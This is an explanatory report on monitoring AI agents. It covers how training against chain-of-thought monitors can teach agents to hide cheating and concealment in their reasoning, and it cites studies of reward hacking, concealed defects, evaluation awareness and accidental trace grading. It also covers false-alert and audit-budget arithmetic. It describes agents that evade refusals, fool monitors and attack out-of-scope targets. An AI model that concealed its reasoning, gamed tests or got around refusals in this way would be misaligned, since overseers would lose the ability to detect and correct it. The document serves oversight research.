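Suppose a developer trains an agent on the payroll case. The grader gives 1 point for an exact cost estimate and half a point for one based on the published salary band. A monitor deducts 1 point if the agent writes that it plans to get Ana's salary despite the refusal. (The numbers are invented.)

| Does the agent seek the refused salary? | Does it write this in its trace? | Task score | Deduction | Total |
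|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes, but it then drops the plan | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| No | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The deduction is zero whenever the trace doesn't mention seeking the salary, so it is the same for an agent that has stopped seeking it and one that still seeks it without saying so. The task score then makes concealment the more rewarding change. An agent that openly seeks the salary gains half a point by giving up the search, but a full point by continuing it and leaving one sentence out of the trace.

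The penalty also applies to an agent that considers using the saved copy and then decides against it. Training would teach this agent to stop writing down the plans it rejects, even though an overseer would want to read them.

The penalty works better on tasks the agent can't do without written reasoning, and a grader that also checks tool calls could catch the saved copy. Neither helps much when the agent subtracts one permitted budget from another.

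### The 2025 demonstration and a smaller repeat

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large demonstration that training can make traces less reliable, in the same paper that compared monitoring traces with monitoring actions. Their agents worked on coding tasks and could cheat the tests instead of writing sound code. When the researchers made a trace monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agents kept cheating but learned to write traces in which the monitor could no longer detect it. The researchers proposed that developers train only against monitors that can't see the trace.

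Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model. The model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each. The reward depended only on those two, so the model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers. When the reward also included a penalty from a trace monitor, cheating fell during roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, and a developer who stopped there would have thought the penalty worked. Cheating then returned as the model learned to write traces that fooled the monitor.

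In a second paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the same way and chose a version that cheated often and hid it well. This version cheated in 86.3 percent of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. Because they chose it for these qualities, the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

The penalty did have some benefit in the first paper's other two settings, where cheating rose more slowly with the monitor in the reward than without it, although the monitor also became less accurate. There was little sign of a problem in the traces themselves, and someone who rated them by how thorough they looked would have thought that training had improved them. In a mathematics setting, a judge model's average rating for how completely the traces explained the answers rose from 2.13 to 3.27 out of 4 when the team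 added the monitor to the reward.

### Pressure that never touches the trace

Training may make reasoning traces less reliable even if the grader never sees them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. First, the same model writes the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so if a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, training that rewards the answer will reinforce the trace too.

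An agent trained never to mention closed files in its reports to the manager could therefore stop mentioning them in its reasoning too, even if no grader read a trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which this kind of concealment carried over to tasks the model had not seen in training.

Traces can become misleading even when nobody penalises the appearance of cheating. In the mathematics setting, a deliberate flaw made the grader accept any negative number as a correct answer. Anwar and colleagues first trained the model on this task score alone. It learned to write what looked like genuine working, with correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative number. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. It also dropped when the model translated theorems into a formal language and the grader checked only that the result compiled, but not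 in the Python setting.

These experiments used small models and tasks with built-in flaws, and in the mathematics setting the prompt hinted at the flaw. They show that output training can degrade traces, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Shorter traces, documents about monitoring, and suspicion of a test

Developers often reward shorter reasoning because it costs less to run. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After 200 training steps with a length penalty, its average trace on a set of hard science questions shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. A judge model's score for the completeness and readability of the traces fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and the drop was smaller on two other sets of questions. That is a modest loss for traces a third as long, but the score is an average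 over ordinary questions, so it doesn't show whether the missing sentences were the ones an overseer would need.

Documents that describe monitoring can also change how a model reasons. The same paper reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The first documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Later ones described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and would have the model shut down if it detected the concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. The resulting model denied the defect in 55.6 percent of the conversations about defective products, and a monitor reading its traces caught 39.5 percent of these denials. The paper gives no detection rate for a model trained only on the first documents, so the figures don't isolate the effect of describing the monitor.

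A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests like its own, which judge models by their behaviour. If an agent respects a refusal in a test but writes that the setup looks artificial, even an otherwise clean trace is weak evidence of what it would do for a real payroll office. If training then teaches it to stop writing down such suspicions, the overseer also loses the warning that the test result may be unreliable.

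Finally, newer models may need less written reasoning than earlier ones for the same task. If a model can do the task without writing out any steps, the trace contains no reasoning to check.

### GPT-6 Astra

Several of these changes appear in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. In an earlier study, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the measurements.

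| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that followed an instruction about how to write the trace | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Coding runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Coding runs with a flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first row shows controllability, for example whether a model can reason entirely in lower-case letters when asked to. The figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer traces are harder to control. Controllability matters because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep evidence out of it.

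Astra was not told to hide anything, but its traces contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap disappeared among longer traces, but it remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In both, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change.

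OpenAI is "fairly confident" that the rise in controllability was not caused by any significant pressure from grading traces, and it has largely ruled out changes in Astra's architecture as a cause. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and the rise correlates with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without a trace may have grown about tenfold. If OpenAI is right about the grading, Astra is evidence that a rule against grading traces isn't enough to preserve them as evidence.

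The fall in serious flags is harder to interpret. Like the zero deduction in the invented table, it could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that it reveals less. Most of the improvement is probably real, because serious flags usually concern visible acts such as deleting data, and Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors saw only its actions. But an agent that works out a refused figure without saying so performs no such act. Flags for credential searches, a common step towards obtaining refused data, also became more frequent.

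Astra's traces still contain useful evidence. The UK institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests and examined a subset of runs in which it was especially likely to attack targets outside the task. Astra discussed the task's limits in its trace in every one of these runs, and it often went on to break them. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, where researchers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it almost never got past a monitor that read the whole trajectory and was set to tolerate many false alarms. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

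OpenAI writes that it won't accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't specify the limit.

### Accidents at two developers

OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces, and Anthropic now treats such exposure as an error, but both have let it happen. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical fault exposed traces to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier fault had exposed traces in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Opus 4's traces were exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

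Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimates that one person could have built a reasonably reliable check in a couple of weeks. It praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new detection system and found that it had made the mistake too. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading reasoning traces during training was unlikely to have done much damage. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised.

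The remaining concern is that training could eliminate rare admissions. The review gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those cases. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The change would be too small to show up in an average score, yet the model might learn never to mention the goal again. Commercial training is so extensive that even this small share could exceed the training in most published experiments. Admissions that an agent is getting round a refusal may be just as rare in ordinary training, so a steady average would give the payroll office little reassurance.

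Redwood Research still thinks focusing too much on such accidents would be a mistake. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, so a new model may learn to write uninformative traces from an old one. Training a model's outputs can also change its traces. These two effects could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### Leave traces alone, or train on them?

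The case against shaping reasoning traces through training is that developers can't replace them once they stop being informative. An honest trace can reveal misbehaviour nobody thought to test for, and penalising a model for admitting misbehaviour in its trace risks losing that evidence.

The best argument for training on traces is that ignoring them can reward an agent for carrying out a bad plan that the developer can read in its trace. In the invented example, without the deduction, an agent that openly seeks the salary earns 1 point, while an agent that respects the refusal earns half a point. Developers may also face commercial and legal pressure to train on traces. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* warns that customers or regulators may give developers a reason to train away the appearance of harmful intent.

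A developer can act on what a trace reveals without scoring the trace. In the payroll case, it could give full marks for an estimate based on the published band. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Fixing the environment seems the better response to a flaw the developer has found, but it still creates some selection pressure, because repairing only the visible flaws will tend to leave misbehaviour that the developer can't see.

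*Monitorability Is Trainable* offers a different kind of training, which rewards traces for being informative instead of penalising what they reveal. For each attempt, the reward is

[log p(output, given its own trace) − log(average p(output, given each trace in the group))] ÷ length of the output

where the group is a set of attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent opens the saved copy in one attempt. If its trace for that attempt made this 80 percent likely, and the average over all the traces was 20 percent, the difference is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every trace were equally vague, it would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative traces, and a second term discourages the model from giving its traces a private meaning. No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

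Anwar and colleagues applied this training to the model that cheated in 86.3 percent of attempts. Cheating fell to 26.6 percent, and the monitor caught 37.4 percent of what remained, up from 1.4 percent. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 to 17 attempts in 100. In the product-defect experiment, denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of them. On the science questions, the training recovered 56 percent of the monitorability lost to the length penalty while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length.

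These results are promising, but the researchers had deliberately damaged the models, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating on the Python tasks. Models might also learn to exploit the reward. In the earlier paper, when GPT-OSS-120B was told in its prompt that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent, but a judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent of traces. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on naturally occurring failures in a large agent.

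### An experiment that would decide

The dispute continues partly because most tests of commercial models measure misbehaviour with monitors that read traces. An experiment needs a record of what the agent did that doesn't depend on what it writes. In the payroll case, researchers could plant a different salary in each source, then tell from the agent's estimate whether it came from the saved copy, the two budgets or the middle of the band.

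They would then train four copies of the same model for equally long:

- one on the task score alone;
- one with a penalty whenever the planted figures show that it obtained the refused salary;
- one with a penalty whenever its trace contains an admission;
- one with a reward for informative traces.

Afterwards, they would test all four copies on refusals and routes absent from their training, and compare the share of runs in which the agent seeks refused information and the monitor misses it. Suppose the first copy seeks refused information in 20 percent of runs and the monitor catches 80 percent of these, so the behaviour goes undetected in 4 percent of all runs. If the copy penalised for admissions does so in only 10 percent of runs but the monitor catches just 20 percent of these, the behaviour goes undetected in 8 percent of all runs, twice the first copy's rate, even though it occurs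 half as often.

The case for leaving traces alone would be much weaker if the penalty on admissions instead reduced undetected seeking and kept it down as training continued. The researchers would have to keep measuring well past the first improvement, since the Python model went back to cheating after about 400 steps. They would also need a large model and commercial-scale training, so in practice a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to run the experiment or give outsiders the means to do so.

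## How many alerts will be false, and how many can people review?

A monitor will flag some honest agents whether it reads tool calls, reasoning traces or both. Someone has to separate these false alerts from the real cases, and how long that takes depends mostly on how rare the real cases are.

### One day's alerts

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 trajectories a day (all the numbers here are invented). The agent is refused access to information in 5,000 of them, and in 100 of those it then tries to get the information indirectly. The monitor catches 90 of those 100 attempts.

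The monitor also flags 1 percent of innocent runs. That sounds low, but there are 99,900 innocent runs, so it raises 999 false alerts. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are real cases, is

precision = real alerts ÷ all alerts = 90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Most of the false alerts come from runs in which nobody refused the agent anything. If the monitor checks only the 5,000 runs that include a refusal, 4,900 of them are innocent. At the same 1 percent false positive rate, it raises 49 false alerts, and precision rises to 65 percent.

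But the false-positive rate will probably be higher than 1 percent. Honest agents retry, switch tools and ask for help after a refusal, so they look more like evaders than the average agent does. If the monitor flags 10 percent of the honest agents that were refused something, it raises 490 false alerts.

| Runs checked | Innocent runs flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time at 15 minutes per alert |
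|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 272 hours |
| The 5,000 with a refusal | 1% | 90 | 49 | 65% | 35 hours |
| The 5,000 with a refusal | 10% | 90 | 490 | 16% | 145 hours |

If a reviewer can read alerts carefully for six hours a day, 145 hours of review would take about 24 people one day. Reviewing a run that lasted several days would probably take longer than fifteen minutes.

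Precision also depends on how often agents seek refused information. If only 10 agents a day did so and the monitor caught 9, it would still raise about 499 false alerts, and precision would fall below 2 percent. So if an operator makes its agents more honest, a larger share of the same monitor's alerts will be false.

If one agent is refused information on Monday and another opens a saved copy of it on Tuesday, checking only refused runs will miss the second agent unless a shared register carries the refusal over to its run.

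### An old problem in network security

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to a small office whose computers log a million records a day. The paper assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten records.

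Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70 percent of intrusions at that false-alarm rate would lower the share to 58 percent, but at 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. The share in the invented example is higher, at 84 percent.

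### How small errors add up over a run

Small error rates per step matter even more in long runs than in the 15-call trajectories mentioned earlier. If a monitor flags a run whenever any step looks bad, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent steps, and makes its errors independently, the share of innocent 200-step runs that it flags is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To flag only 1 percent of such runs, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000. The operator could instead require two flagged steps before raising an alert, which would reduce the share of these runs that raise one from 18 percent to just under 2 percent. But this rule could miss an agent that needs only one step to open a saved copy.

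False alarms usually aren't independent. If one harmless habit, such as listing a folder after a refusal, causes most of them, they will be concentrated in a few runs. In the extreme case, where every step of an affected run triggers a false alarm, the monitor flags only 0.1 percent of runs. An operator can measure how concentrated the false alarms are by running the monitor on old logs and counting flagged runs as well as flagged steps.

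### What deployed monitors report

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the automated check in its coding agent. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

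These rates are per action. If false blocks were independent, an innocent run with 200 such calls would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false block. In practice, the share of affected runs may be much lower. Anthropic reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include a denial, and some of those denials were presumably justified.

The tests cover dangerous actions in general, so they don't measure how well the check recognises attempts to get around a refusal. But the check should block one very similar kind of action. After an authentication error, an agent began searching files and settings for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

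Rates measured on ordinary traffic may not hold on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the same product, running on an older Claude model, in 128 constructed scenarios such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how clearly the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions (19.8 percent) and missed 115 of the 142 dangerous ones (81 percent). A language model labelled the actions with some human checking, so some labels may be wrong.

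Even so, 27 of the 49 blocked actions were dangerous, a precision of 55 percent. Precision was that high only because more than half of all the actions were dangerous. If a monitor had the same error rates on the 5,000 refused runs, it would raise 19 real alerts and 971 false ones, a precision of 2 percent.

Among the other deployed monitors discussed here, only OpenAI's Codex reviewer has a comparable figure. It rejected roughly 0.9 percent of user-approved requests. None of these figures covers the hours people spend on alerts, so an operator has to measure its own reviewers' workload.

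### Spending the audit budget

An audit budget is the number of alerts an overseer can review in a given period, or the number of hours available for review. Suppose the operator has 30 hours of review time a day, enough for 120 alerts, and the monitor raises 580 alerts a day. If reviewers pick 120 at random, they will find about 19 of the 90 real cases among the 580.

Raising the threshold works better. The monitor might then catch only 60 real cases but flag just 60 innocent runs, which exactly fills the review budget of 120 alerts. It misses 40 real cases instead of 10, but reviewers find three times as many real cases. The operator should still record how many more cases the monitor misses because of the review limit, since a full queue every day can look like complete coverage.

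The operator could also keep the lenient threshold and add a slower, costlier check between the monitor and the reviewers. If that check cleared 450 of the 490 innocent runs and wrongly cleared 10 real attempts, reviewers would again get 120 alerts, 80 of them real.

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a second check with written reasoning. According to Anthropic, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and adding the second check cut this to 0.4 percent. However, the share of dangerous actions missed in the set of 52 rose from about 7 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A second check of refused runs could likewise mistake a manager's "get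 me the figure today" for consent.

Reviewers should also see the most harmful cases first. Multiplying the chance that an alert is real by the harm it would involve gives a rough ranking. A 10 percent chance that an agent obtained patients' records deserves attention before a 60 percent chance that it worked out next month's canteen budget. When Anthropic analysed flagged sessions, it had a model grade harm from 0 (a reversible change to a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). A scale for refused information would have to measure other things, such as how many people the information concerns and whether anyone outside the run has seen it.

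### Reviewers make mistakes too

The example so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. Testers stopped about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

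Anthropic published the study to argue for replacing such prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Clicking through prompts in the middle of other work is also quite different from spending 15 minutes on an alert. But the decline over a session should worry anyone who plans to give reviewers hundreds of mostly false alerts. According to The Indian Express, METR says one way its own basic monitor could fail is if a reviewer wrongly clears an action.

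An operator can measure how often reviewers miss real cases by planting known cases in the queue, much as Anthropic planted its commands. If reviewers miss one planted case in five, they are probably missing about 16 of the 80 real ones that reach them.

### What a random sample can rule out

To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged runs, because the alerts don't include missed cases. In the example with 580 alerts, the monitor leaves 4,420 refused runs unflagged, and the operator doesn't know that ten of them are real cases.

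Suppose reviewers read 300 of these runs and find no missed cases. The true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 1 percent, or about 44 a day. The monitor would then be catching 90 of 134 cases, or 67 percent, rather than 90 percent.

If ten of the 4,420 runs are real cases, a sample of 300 will contain none of them about half the time. Reviewers would need to read about 1,300 runs without finding a case to bring the upper limit on the number of real cases down to ten.

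Sampling also takes a lot of reviewers' time, since 300 runs at 15 minutes each take 75 hours. An operator could instead review ten runs a day and reach 300 in a month. That would take two and a half hours a day, but it gives only a monthly average, so a sudden change after a model update could go unnoticed for weeks. It may help to sample more heavily from runs just below the threshold, as long as the operator corrects for this when estimating the total. The sample should also include a few runs with no recorded refusal, in case the monitor missed one.

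Even a much larger test with no false alarms leaves the true rate uncertain. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that no false positives in 10,000 samples is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.04 percent. At 100,000 runs a day, that could mean 38 false alerts daily. The test itself can also cause false alarms. In the paper, a component that looks for unusual request rates flagged many harmless samples because the test software was sending about 250 a second.

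### Matching the response to the confidence

When most alarms are false, acting on every one wastes a lot of effort, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes a waiting-time policy for responding to alarms. An overseer of agents has more options than acting or waiting, because some responses barely disrupt an honest agent's work.

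| Response | Cost to an honest run | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to explain | Seconds | Almost any alert | The agent may give a plausible excuse |
| Notify the access owner | Little, but it takes the owner's time | The scope is unclear, or the agent may have reached the data | An owner who gets too many notices stops reading them |
| Withdraw a tool | The part of the task that needs it | The concern is about one route, such as the folder with the saved copy | The agent may find another route |
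| Pause the run | Delay until someone has reviewed it | The case is probably real, or the harm would be irreversible | All the work stops |

How confident the overseer needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that the response would prevent if it is, and C the cost to an honest run if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

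p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that leaking Ana's salary would do 500 euros' worth of harm and pausing an honest run costs 50 euros. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real case is above 9 percent, so even an alert with 16 percent precision justifies it. If cancelling an honest run would lose work worth 2,000 euros, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. These sums are hard to estimate in practice, but an operator should save the state of a paused run so that it can continue, because losing the work makes a false alert much more expensive.

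Questioning the agent works best when the monitor can check the answer. "Which document did the 80,000 come from?" is better than "Did you respect the refusal?" because the monitor can compare the answer with the tool results. The agent should not be able to send its report while it is answering.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the run continues. The agent gets the reason for the denial, and Anthropic instructs it to find a safer path and not to route around the block. A false alarm usually means one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available. An honest agent can easily reach the limit by trying the same wrongly blocked action three times, because the check is likely to make the same mistake each time. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would be extremely unlikely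 at a rate of 0.4 percent.

Wrongly stopping honest work wastes time, and it also burdens some users far more than others. If the invented operator paused every flagged run, it would interrupt 490 honest runs a day, all for users whose agents had already been refused something. So the users with the tightest permissions would bear nearly all the delays.

People who are interrupted too often also turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that before auto mode became Claude Code's default, 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. A monitor that users can switch off therefore needs a low false-positive rate to stay in use.

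### OpenAI's half-hour rule

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag something concerning. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour, and they must clear the alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

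The rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June could have let the test continue only if they showed that the scanning alert was false, but the alert was correct.

Half an hour can still be too long. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded the file that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their credentials. By 05:04, other agents could read the credentials on the message board. An alert about the upload could have met both of OpenAI's time limits and still come too late. Actions that harmful need a check that blocks them before they run.

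The rule is practical only if few alerts qualify. If the hypothetical operator applied it to all 580 alerts, it would need more than six reviewers on duty around the clock, and more to meet the time limit during busy periods. The severity levels that OpenAI is developing for escalation could limit how many alerts qualify.

### The cost of looking back

Reviewing records can become a much larger job when nobody does it at the time. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's search of its old runs covers 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month. A person reading without a break would need 66 million years to get through the data, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, so AI models do most of the sifting.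 The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to devote even more computing power to the review.

By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The company said it would "err on the side of notification" when its models' activity exposed a possible weakness, even where it was unclear whether the information was meant to be public. That seems right for past events, because a notice doesn't interrupt an agent's run and the access owner knows what it meant to keep private. It also leaves part of the review to each organisation, which has to search its own logs to find out whether its alert was false.
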